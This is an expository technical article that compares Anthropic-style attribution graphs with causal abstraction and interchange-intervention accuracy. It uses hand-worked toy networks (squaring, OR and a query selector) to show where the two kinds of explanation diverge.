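# Attribution graphs judged by causal abstraction and interchange interventions

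## How an attribution graph is built and how causal abstraction tests an explanation

An attribution graph maps how a language model computes one token (a word or a piece of a word) in response to one prompt. Its nodes are quantities inside the model, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and the number on each arrow measures how much one quantity contributes to another. The graphs took their current form in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

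Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a complicated one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents it as relating causal models at different levels of detail through maps between their states and between the interventions on them. Researchers have used it to analyse weather patterns, human brains and neural networks (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Abstraction*). An interchange intervention tests whether a simple model accurately describes a neural network. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with those from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the simple model predicts.

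Attribution graphs and causal abstraction both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal workings. An attribution graph is built from the network and then interpreted in terms of concepts, while causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis stated in concepts and checks it against the network. Ameisen and colleagues regard their attribution graph method as similar in spirit to causal abstraction, except that the older techniques usually need a task specification or some other supervision and theirs does not. Whether a graph drawn for one prompt would meet the standard of causal abstraction depends on the details of both the graph and the theory.

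### Features and the cross-layer transcoder

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called its embedding, and keeps a running sum of vectors at every token position, called the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and add their results back into it. Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, they compute an attention pattern, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and use it to take a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately and apply a nonlinear function to many internal units, called neurons. A normalisation step before each layer divides the vector by a measure of its size. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.

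Neurons make poor units for an explanation because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated concepts. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many of them. Interpretability researchers therefore train a separate network to express the activations as features, which are sparsely active units that often match a concept a person can name.

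The auxiliary network behind attribution graphs is a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder takes the input of one MLP layer and predicts that layer's output by way of sparse features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the feature activations there and ŷ(ℓ) for the predicted MLP output, the two equations are

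a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. W_enc holds the direction in the stream that each feature responds to, and W_dec holds the vectors that each feature writes. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty that pushes most activations to zero. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent.

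Letting features write across layers shortens the graphs but can hide interactions between features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produce a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses all of them into features at layer 1. Across the two graphs for this prompt, the average path length falls from 3.7 to 2.3. But the per-layer graph also contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that alternately reinforce each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the original model computes that way, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism. The units of the explanation therefore already have a causal structure before anyone draws a graph.

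### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

The replacement model uses the transcoder's prediction in place of every MLP output in the transformer and leaves attention unchanged. It matches the original model only roughly. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token agreed with the original's on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had restricted this set to prompts where the original predicts the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence. Errors at early layers feed into later ones and compound.

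To study a prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on that prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) list the substitutions in *DifFRACT*, which extends the method to image generators. They run the original model once and store what it computes. Each normalisation step then uses the denominator from that run. Attention layers keep their attention patterns from that run and still transform and move vectors, which is a linear operation once the attention weights are constant. Each MLP is replaced by its transcoder plus a stored reconstruction error, which is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

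On this input, the two models match at every layer. Both start with the same embeddings. If their residual streams agree going into a layer, the stored attention pattern and denominator are the ones the original would compute there, and the transcoder's prediction plus its stored error equals the true MLP output by definition. The streams therefore also agree coming out of the layer, and so on up to the logits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses this construction on language models, explains that the match holds only for this input because the error terms are specific to it. On another prompt, the stored errors and attention patterns would be wrong.

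This argument holds however bad the transcoder is. If its features never activated, it would predict zero everywhere, the stored errors would equal the full MLP outputs, and the local replacement model would still reproduce every logit of the original. Exact agreement on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the features capture anything. Ameisen and colleagues compare the relation to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the two models respond to perturbations. They measured it separately and found that it declines as a perturbation travels through more layers.

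### Edges and what they add up to

The graph has nodes for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, for every active feature at every position, for the reconstruction errors and for the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source node s to a target node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target. To obtain w, take the vectors that s writes into the stream and carry them along every linear route to the place where t reads. A route may go straight up the stream at the same position, or pass through attention heads at their stored weights, but not through another feature. Add up what arrives and measure how far it points in the direction to which t responds. In calculus terms, w(s→t) is the derivative of t's pre-activation (its value before the threshold) with respect to a_s,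 with every nonlinearity held constant.

Since everything between features is now linear, the pre-activation h_t of a target is the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ A(s→t), over all sources s

Mazur and colleagues add a constant for the network's biases, which have no node of their own. A target with incoming edges of 5, −2 and 1 has a pre-activation of 4. If its threshold is 3, the target is active with a value of 4. Halving the first source's activation lowers the sum to 1.5, so the target switches off and its outgoing edges no longer describe anything.

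Descriptions of the method differ on whether the local replacement model keeps the feature thresholds. For Ameisen and colleagues it does, and they are its only remaining nonlinearities. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which adapts the method to models that take images as well as text, freezes the thresholding functions along with everything else and describes the model as linear around the prompt. The two descriptions are compatible because, as Mazur and colleagues state, the model is linear, apart from constants, as long as the set of active features stays the same. Experiments on the local replacement model can therefore switch features on and off, while the attribution graph records the model's linear behaviour for one set of active features.

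That restriction hides some causes. The graph shows only active features, but a model's answer may depend on a feature that something else has suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers found that features for known people and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers, and sometimes why it invents an answer, requires knowing what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but a default graph has no node for them. The researchers find such features by comparing a prompt about a real person with one about a made-up name, which already takes the analysis beyond a single prompt.

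Unlike the other nodes, an error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder does not capture how that part of the MLP output was computed. Error nodes can dominate the graph when a prompt is unlike the transcoder's training data. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model refuses a disguised request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, and the features behind the refusal cannot be traced to their origin.

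### Pruning and supernodes

Even for short prompts the edges can run into the millions, so researchers cut the graph down before reading it. Their pruning algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is then

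B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The algorithm uses B to calculate each node's influence on the output. It keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80 per cent of the total, then keeps the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. For one acronym prompt, they also report a completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features and tokens rather than from errors and pruned nodes. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default setting's 55, and 0.58 with 27. After nodes are pruned, the remaining edges into a feature no longer sum to its pre-activation. The ranking uses absolute values, so it measures how much passes along a path but not whether two large contributions cancel.

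Pruned graphs are still too large to take in at once, and many of their features do nearly the same job. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three different features are active on the word "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one supernode. The simplified graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to a supernode for saying its first letter, then to "say DAG" and the output. Features for being inside an acronym also contribute. The word "National" hardly matters in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

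A person decides which features belong together and what to call them, because no automatic procedure produced good enough groupings. The published diagrams also leave out parts of the graph that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an arithmetic prompt, and the researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour such a diagram explains on its own. The reader therefore sees perhaps a dozen named boxes, which are several steps away from the exact sums over thousands of nodes in the full graph.

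### When one causal model describes another

Geiger and colleagues set out a general theory of what would make such a simplified explanation true. They define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network fits this definition exactly, with its neurons as the variables and its weights and activation functions as the mechanisms. Solve(M) denotes the assignment of values to all variables of model M that satisfies every mechanism. A network without loops has exactly one such assignment, which an ordinary forward pass computes.

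A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants, and everything downstream recomputes as usual. M_I denotes the model M after intervention I. Concepts in neural networks are usually spread over many neurons that overlap with those of other concepts, so Geiger and colleagues extend the definition to interventions on features. They require only that, as with hard interventions, the order does not matter when intervening on two different features, and a second intervention on the same feature replaces the first.

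Now take two models, a low-level model L, the network, and a high-level model H, the proposed explanation. An alignment map connects them. It assigns to each variable of H its own group of variables in L, with no overlaps, and leaves any remaining variables of L unassigned. For each group it also has a rule that says which values of the group stand for which value of the high-level variable. These rules yield a translation τ from complete states of the network to complete states of H, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on H. H is an exact abstraction of L when, for every intervention I that has a translation,

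τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

The left side intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting state. The right side translates the intervention first, applies it to the simple model H and runs H. If the two sides always agree, one can reason about the network by reasoning about H. The equation covers every variable of H, including intermediate ones, so a model that gets the right output through wrong intermediate values fails. H also cannot contain variables that nobody can manipulate in the network, because ω must map some intervention on the network to each intervention on H under consideration.

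Any alignment map can be broken down into three operations. Marginalisation drops variables, variable merge joins groups of variables into one, and value merge treats different values as the same. Geiger and colleagues illustrate value merge with a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Preparing an attribution graph involves similar operations. Pruning drops variables, grouping into supernodes joins them, and a label such as "say the first letter of this word" treats many activation values as one. But marginalisation preserves the influence that passed through a dropped variable by connecting its causes directly to its effects, while pruning loses that influence by removing the node and its edges. Researchers also choose what to merge by looking at activity and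 edges on the prompt, whereas in an exact abstraction a merge is correct only if the equation above still holds afterwards.

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and in a trained network it usually fails somewhere. Approximate abstraction measures how similar the two sides of the equation are. It requires a similarity measure for high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarize the similarities. Two researchers who choose different distributions can get different scores for the same network and hypothesis.

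### Interchange interventions

A network has infinitely many possible internal states, and most of them correspond to no value in a simple high-level model. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only values that the network itself produces on some input. The experimenter picks a base input and a source input, runs the network on the source, and records the values of the neurons aligned with a high-level variable. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input with those neurons fixed at the recorded values, calculates the result of the same swap in the high-level model, and checks whether the two outputs agree. One intervention can also swap several variables, using values from several sources.

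Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. Geiger and co-workers introduced the intervention in papers from 2020 and 2021 and the accuracy measure in 2022. IIA is a special case of approximate abstraction in which similarity is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise. It is more lenient than the exact equation, which also compares intermediate variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap gives the right result for every variable of the high-level model. It also points out that an average does not show where the failures lie. At 90 per cent accuracy, the errors may be scattered over all inputs or confined to one kind of input on which the explanation is always wrong.

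When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to how often the high-level model's output matches the network's. The perfect agreement between a local replacement model and the original model on their shared prompt is also measured without interventions, so it doesn't establish whether the two would still agree under an intervention.

The procedure also determines most of the alignment map. The experimenter chooses only which neurons correspond to which high-level variable and how to read the inputs. Running both models on the same input fills in the rest, because the values the neurons take are then mapped to the value the high-level variable takes. If two inputs produce identical neuron values but different high-level values, the map is contradictory and the abstraction fails at once. If no input produces a given set of neuron values, the map is undefined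 there, so an intervention that sets the neurons to those values has no high-level translation and the theory makes no prediction about it. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) reaches the same limit from the general mathematics of abstraction, in which an interchange abstraction is a constructive abstraction (the kind that assigns groups of low-level variables to high-level ones) restricted to a particular family of input states.

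### Hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this on a small task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, Y₁ for whether the first pair is equal and Y₂ for whether the second is, and returns True when they match.

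They wrote the weights of the low-level neural network by hand. Each shape enters as two random numbers, and the first hidden layer has eight neurons, four aligned with Y₁ and four with Y₂. The network uses the absolute differences between the shapes in a pair. A layer of rectified units can compute these by keeping the positive and negative parts of each difference in separate neurons, since each unit returns zero for negative numbers. Each pair needs four neurons because there are two differences, one for each number, and each has a positive and a negative part. All four neurons are zero if the shapes are equal, and at least one is positive otherwise.

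Take (△, △, △, □) as the base input and (□, △, △, △) as the source. The algorithm predicts the following:

| Run | Y₁: first pair equal? | Y₂: second pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | True | False | False |
| Source | False | True | False |
| Base with Y₁ from the source | False | False | True |
| Base with Y₂ from the source | True | True | True |

Neither input gives True by itself. If copying the values of four neurons from the source run into the base run flips the network's output to True, then those neurons encode whether the first pair is equal, in a form that the rest of the network uses. A base and source are an informative pair if the high-level model predicts that the intervention will change the output.

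Three shapes in four places give 81 inputs. That makes 81² = 6,561 interchange interventions for a single intermediate variable, and 81³ = 531,441 that take Y₁ and Y₂ from two different sources. The handmade network satisfies the exact equation on all of them, as code accompanying the paper verifies. When a network is trained on the task in the usual way, its weights don't indicate whether it implements the algorithm. The researchers learned a rotation of the trained network's hidden layer, and in the rotated coordinates the algorithm was again an abstraction of the network.

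Part of an accuracy score can come from pairs where the swap should change nothing. In this example, a third of the inputs have an equal first pair, so Y₁ differs between base and source in 2 × 27 × 54 = 2,916 of the 6,561 combinations. In the other 3,645, the algorithm predicts no change. Suppose someone aligned Y₁ with neurons that register the first pair but that no later layer uses. Swapping them would never alter the output, yet on a network that solves the task the hypothesis would still score 3,645 out of 6,561, or 56 per cent. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of pairs in which the algorithm predicts a change.

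The alignment map is undefined for some interventions in this example too. Setting the four neurons of an unequal pair to zero gives them the values they have for an equal pair, so the map translates this intervention as setting Y₁ to True. Multiplying them by −1 instead makes at least one neuron negative, which no input can do to a rectified unit. This intervention has no translation, so the network's resulting behavior can neither support nor contradict the algorithm.

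### From one graph to a test

The experiments that accompany attribution graphs are mostly of this second kind. To check the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original value, held attention patterns at their stored values, and observed what happened to later supernodes and to the output. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the researchers commonly use negative multiples instead. But a transcoder feature's activation is never negative on a real input. Suppressing "Digital" and "Analytics" in this way weakened the supernode for saying "DA", as the graph predicts. This is evidence that they influence that supernode, but it doesn't establish whether the "Digital" supernode carries the initial letter or only something else the model needs to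 complete the acronym.

Part of the agreement was also bound to occur, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a fixed linear quantity. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that steering is nearly certain to confirm it. Their real test is of the later effects, when the second feature acts on a third and on the output.

An interchange test of the acronym graph would need a second prompt, such as one about a fictional National Statistical Analytics Group. The experimenter would replace the values of the "Digital" supernode with those from the corresponding position in the new run, and the output should change from "DAG" to "SAG". Any other result would count against the label. But the graph alone does not provide enough information to run this test. It has only one value for each node, while an alignment map needs at least two, and the features active on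 "Statistical" may not be among its nodes. Its edges are sums that hold for one prompt, while its labels suggest what the model would do on others. Which of these claims could a swap between prompts confirm or refute?

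## Three small networks worked by hand

A swap between prompts can refute a causal model only if the model predicts a definite result for that swap. An attribution graph comes in several versions, from the full set of sums down to a drawing with a dozen boxes, and these versions make different predictions. The differences are easiest to see in networks with two or three inputs, where a reader can list every possible intervention and check the results by hand.

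### What could serve as the high-level model

The simplest candidate is the linear graph itself. Its variables are the nodes, and the mechanism of each node is a weighted sum:

a_t = c_t + Σ w(s→t) · a_s

Here c_t is a constant for the biases. The model has no thresholds, so the formula applies to any values, including negative ones.

The local replacement model is a second candidate. It has the same weights as the linear graph but applies each feature's threshold to the incoming sum. It also includes the features that were inactive on the prompt, which an intervention may switch on. The two models can disagree even about a single feature. In the earlier example, the target had a threshold of 3, and halving one source lowered the incoming sum to 1.5. The linear graph gives the target a value of 1.5, while the local replacement model gives it 0 because the sum is below the threshold.

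Readers of a published analysis mostly see the labelled supernode diagram rather than either of these. The diagram has boxes and arrows but no mechanisms, so it doesn't specify what a box does when two arrows into it conflict. To turn it into a causal model, someone must choose a set of values for each box and a rule for combining them. For the prompt that ends in "DAG", a natural choice is three variables for the initials of the three words, each with 26 possible values, and an output that strings the letters together. That model predicts the output for every three-word name, although the evidence for it comes from only one such name.

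The linear graph makes numerical predictions about one set of active features, while the local replacement model makes them about any set. The diagram makes predictions about concepts once someone has supplied its rules. Evidence for one of these three need not be evidence for the others.

### One prompt leaves nothing to swap

An interchange intervention on k variables, each with its own source, requires a base and k sources, so there are n^(k+1) ways to choose them from n inputs. If the only input available is the prompt from which the researchers drew the graph, there is just one way for any k, with that prompt as the base and every source. The swaps then leave every value unchanged, and the test only checks whether the candidate gives the right output on the prompt.

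All three candidates score 100 per cent, the first two by construction and the diagram because its author knew the output before drawing it. A diagram that traced "DAG" only to the opening bracket would also score 100 per cent.

Geiger and colleagues require an alignment map to reach every value of each high-level variable, and in an interchange analysis the map covers only internal values that some input produces. With a single prompt, each group of neurons has one value, so each high-level variable can have only one too. The definitions therefore rule out a variable whose values are the 26 letters, rather than just leaving it untested. The test becomes informative with a second prompt, which provides a second value to swap in.

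Adding inputs without swapping anything inside the network doesn't solve the problem either. A forum post, *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, shows this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The experimenters enumerated its subcircuits, meaning every choice of which neurons and connections to keep, and found several that gave the right answer on all four inputs. Many of these were not contained in one another, and some had the same number of connections arranged differently, so choosing the smallest did not identify a single subcircuit. They then added noise to the inputs and tried values far outside the training range, such as (0, 10). For a second network, trained almost without noise, one subcircuit held up better under noise and a different one did better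 on the distant inputs. The post acknowledges that this is a toy setting, but finding the right subcircuit should be easier in a toy setting with a known answer than in a larger network.

### Network 1: the right values with the wrong slope

The first network squares its input, f(x) = x², and receives only 0 or 1. Its transcoder has one feature, which copies the input, g(x) = x. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the transcoder reconstructs the output perfectly and no error node is necessary.

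Call the squared value y, and let the rest of the network pass y on to the output. There are four pairs of base and source. When an experimenter copies y from the source run into the base run, the network outputs the square of the source and the transcoder model outputs the source, and these are equal for all four pairs. Two of the pairs are informative because the swap should change the output, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and the model gets both right. Swapping x instead of y also gives a perfect score.

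But the slope of f at 1 is 2, while the slope of g is 1. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's output rises by 0.21 and the model's by 0.10. The discrepancy is larger when x is multiplied by −1, the factor Ameisen and colleagues used to steer the acronym supernodes. The square of −1 is 1, so the network's output does not change. The linear graph predicts −1, and a model with a threshold at zero predicts 0.

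No additional swap between these inputs would expose the error. Consider the family of functions

g_c(x) = x + c · x(x − 1)

The second term is zero at both 0 and 1, so every member of the family agrees with f on both inputs and passes every interchange test. The slope at 1 is 1 + c, which can be any number. The transcoder has c = 0 and the original network has c = 1. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore does not constrain the effect of an infinitesimal change.

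The converse also fails. The line 2x − 1 has the same value and slope as x² at x = 1, so it predicts the effect of small changes there better than g does. But at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 0, so a swap from 1 to 0 refutes it.

Squaring two numbers may look contrived, but transcoders can learn a mechanism of this kind without anyone arranging it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of a vector. The layer does this with two rectified units per coordinate, and transcoders ordinarily find the same solution. He then repeated one data point many times in the training set, a vector p with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder acquired a feature that recognises p as a whole and writes p as its output:

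y += p · ReLU( λ p·x − b )

The original layer contains nothing specific to p. The shortcut arises because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three. If λ = 1, b = 2 and this is the only feature active near p, then at p the sum p·x is 3, the feature's value is 1, and the output is correct. Lowering the first coordinate of the input from 1 to 0.9 lowers only the first coordinate of the original layer's output. However, it also lowers the feature's value to 0.9, and the feature then lowers all three output coordinates. An attribution graph for p would therefore contain edges from each input coordinate to outputs that it does not affect in the original layer.

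A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of all the slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs. In Olah's example, the true Jacobian at p is diagonal, but the transcoder's is not. When he added a penalty on the difference between the two matrices, the feature for p disappeared, although the features for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated. He presents all of this as preliminary and with low confidence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies the same idea to Google's Gemma models, measuring a transcoder's faithfulness by how similar its Jacobian is to that of the MLP it replaces.

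Some wrong mechanisms do fail an interchange test. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes one in a toy model of Boolean logic, where a cross-layer transcoder can replace a circuit of several successive steps with a sum of one-step circuits that behaves the same way. In a minimal version, the first layer computes u = x and the second computes y = u. A cross-layer feature that reads x can write to both outputs directly, so the replacement has arrows from x to u and from x to y but none from u to y. If both are run on x = 1 with u copied from a run on x = 0, the network's output falls to 0 while the replacement's remains 1. The swap reveals the error because it makes u differ from x, which never happens on real inputs. In Network 1, by contrast, no combination of swaps produces a value of x other than 0 or 1.

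### Network 2: when two inputs matter only together

The second network computes OR, which is 1 if at least one of two bits is 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂

The transcoder's features are these same two units, so its values and slopes are both correct, and anything that goes wrong has another cause. At the base input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1, and the output is 1.

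Both hidden units are active, so the linear graph drops the rectification and computes y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1. Each input has an edge of +1 to each hidden unit, and the output is h₁ minus h₂, so each input's two paths to the output cancel. The output of 1 comes entirely from the constant in h₂. The linear graph therefore predicts an output of 1 whatever values an experimenter copies into the inputs.

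For swaps of a single input this is correct. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves x₂ at 1, and the OR of the two is still 1. There are eight such swaps, since either input can take its value from any of four sources, and the linear graph gets all eight right. Swapping both inputs together gives the following:

| Source of both inputs | Sum for h₁ | Sum for h₂ | Network | Linear graph | Graph with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
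| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The linear graph fails only for the source (0, 0), where it gives h₂ a value of −1 and subtracts it. A rectified unit returns 0 instead. The local replacement model restores the thresholds, so it passes for this source too.

The linear graph predicts no change for any of the twelve swaps into this base, and it is right about eleven of them, or 92 per cent. It therefore has no informative pairs of its own, so evaluating it requires a competing hypothesis that does predict changes. If that hypothesis is OR itself, the only informative case from this base is the joint swap from (0, 0), which the linear graph gets wrong.

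Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje described this type of failure, which they called saturation, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017). The output of their example network also stays at 1 when either of two inputs falls from 1 to 0, so knocking out one input at a time and taking gradients both give each input an importance of zero. The network has one hidden unit, which is 1 when both inputs are 0, falls to 0 by the time the inputs add up to 1, and suppresses the output while it is positive. On binary inputs, the network computes the same function as Network 2. At (1, 1), however, its hidden unit is inactive, so an attribution graph that showed only active units would contain no hidden nodes, whereas the graph for Network 2 contains two with cancelling edges. The graphs should differ because the mechanisms do, but a reader couldn't learn from either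 graph that switching off both inputs changes the output.

A reasonable labelled diagram for Network 2 has a single box between inputs and output, labelled "at least one input is on". We then have to choose which hidden units belong to the box. Suppose we choose h₁ alone. In the run on (0, 1), at least one input is on and h₁ is 1. Copying that 1 into the run on (1, 1), where h₂ is also 1, makes the output fall to 0. The hypothesis fails because it predicts an output of 1.

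The box could instead contain both units. Their joint values are (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1), and the label is false for (0, 0) and true for the other two. Copying both values from any source makes the output equal to the OR of the source. The interchange therefore succeeds for all 16 pairs of base and source, including the six in which the output should change.

The successful grouping puts h₁ and h₂ together, which the usual practice would discourage. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Here h₁ raises the output and h₂ lowers it, so a researcher following that guideline would put them in separate supernodes, and neither would represent the concept. Causal abstraction permits any grouping that passes the swap tests, whatever the signs of the effects, and in this network only the grouping of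 h₁ with h₂ passes.

### Network 3: a selector with its selection frozen

The third network has three inputs: two bits, b₁ and b₂, and a query q that picks one of them. If q is 1 the output is b₁, and if q is 2 the output is b₂. This is a miniature of what an attention head does when it looks up a value at one position rather than another. It can be written as

y = α₁(q) · b₁ + α₂(q) · b₂

where the weights (α₁, α₂) are (1, 0) for the first query and (0, 1) for the second. An attribution graph stores the weights from the base run and treats them as constants. The query then has no route to the output. If the base is q = 1, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0, the graph has an edge of 1 from b₁ and nothing from q.

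The hypothesis here is the selection rule, "output the bit to which q points", tested on the frozen network by swapping q. The 8 inputs give 64 pairs of base and source. In 32 of them, the base and source have the same query, so the output should not change. In 16 more, the queries differ but the two bits of the base are equal, so again the output should not change. Only the remaining 16 pairs are informative, because there the output should change. The frozen network never responds to a swap of q, so it agrees with the hypothesis on 48 pairs, a score of 0.75, but on none of the informative ones.

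A score of 0.75 might pass for a decent approximation. It is in fact what any model would obtain that ignored the query altogether and was otherwise perfect, and it depends on the choice of inputs. If queries and bits are independent,

score = 1 − P(queries differ) × P(bits differ)

The same frozen network scores 0.95 when the bits differ in only one input out of ten, and 0.5 when they always differ. Its accuracy on informative pairs is 0 in each case.

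Restoring the thresholds repaired Network 2 but does not help here, because the local replacement model also freezes attention. The problem also arises with small changes. If we replace the hard choice with a gradual one, b₁ gets the weight σ(q) and b₂ gets 1 − σ(q), where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope of the output with respect to q is then σ′(q) · (b₁ − b₂), which is one quarter at q = 0 with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The graph's value for this slope is zero, because the method stops derivatives from passing through attention patterns. So even at its own prompt, the graph is a correct linear approximation of the original network only for effects that leave attention and normalisation unchanged.

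Swaps of the bits, by contrast, succeed every time. If q is 1 in the base, copying b₁ from a source sets the output to the source's bit in both versions, and copying b₂ changes nothing in either. The frozen model correctly shows which value moves once the selection has been made, but it doesn't show how the selection is made. Ameisen and colleagues similarly say that their graphs show what information flows between positions but not why the model moved it. How much this omission matters in practice depends on how often the choice of position determines the output on real prompts.

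### Which "what if" each side answers

The failures in these networks have separate causes, and they correspond to separate differences between the counterfactuals on the two sides.

| | Linear attribution graph | Interchange test of a causal abstraction | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change | A slope at one point, extended in a straight line | The whole distance between values that two real inputs produce | Network 1 passes the swaps with the wrong slope |
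| Number of variables changed | One source per edge, with joint effects equal to the sum of separate ones | Any group of aligned variables, from one source or several | Network 2 changes only when both inputs do |
| What is held fixed | Attention patterns, normalisation denominators, reconstruction errors and the set of active features | Only the swapped variables, while everything after them recomputes | Network 3 has a frozen selection |
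| Range of inputs | The prompt from which the graph comes | Every base and source in a chosen set | With one prompt, every candidate passes |

The local replacement model lies between the two columns. It lets the set of active features change but shares the other constants with the linear graph. Both the model and the graph can disagree with the original transformer, because their weights may come from a substitute with the wrong slopes, as in Network 1.

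Neither column of the table is simply stricter than the other. In Network 1, the transcoder passes every interchange test but mispredicts the effect of a small increase in x, while the tangent line predicts that effect well but fails the swap. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines abstraction relative to a set of queries, where a query is a use to which someone puts a model, such as calculating the output after an intervention on a given variable. One model abstracts another if the condition for exact abstraction holds for each query in the set. Whether a graph is a causal abstraction therefore depends on which queries are specified. In Network 2, for example, a linear graph may satisfy the condition for single-input swaps but violate it for joint swaps.

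The set of inputs needs the same care, even in a test that uses many prompts. *Bucketing the Good Apples* tests a language model on prompts that list several groups of entities and then ask about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model retrieves the answer using a variable for the group's position in the list. The experimenters took 512 prompts that the model answered correctly and performed interchange interventions between pairs of them, replacing the entire residual stream vector at the last token. They linked two prompts whenever the hypothesis held perfectly for the pair. The linked prompts formed clusters, mostly of prompts that asked about groups near the beginning or the end of the list. The hypothesis accurately describes the model within such a cluster but not over the whole set, so a researcher who tested only two prompts from one cluster would have found no fault with it.

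### LIME and integrated gradients as causal abstractions

Explanations that concern a single input are older than attribution graphs, and Geiger and colleagues show how two popular ones fit into causal abstraction. The first is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It explains one prediction of a complicated model L by training a simple, readable model H to imitate it on a neighbourhood Δ of similar inputs. The quality of the imitation is the average distance between the two outputs:

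LIME(H, L, Δ) = (1/|Δ|) · Σ Distance( L(z), H(z) ), over all z in Δ

Feeding a model an input counts as an intervention on its input variable. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat both models as two-variable chains, in which the input causes the output, and leave out everything in between. If the translation maps are identity maps, every input in Δ has equal weight, and the summary is an average, then the LIME score is a case of approximate abstraction.

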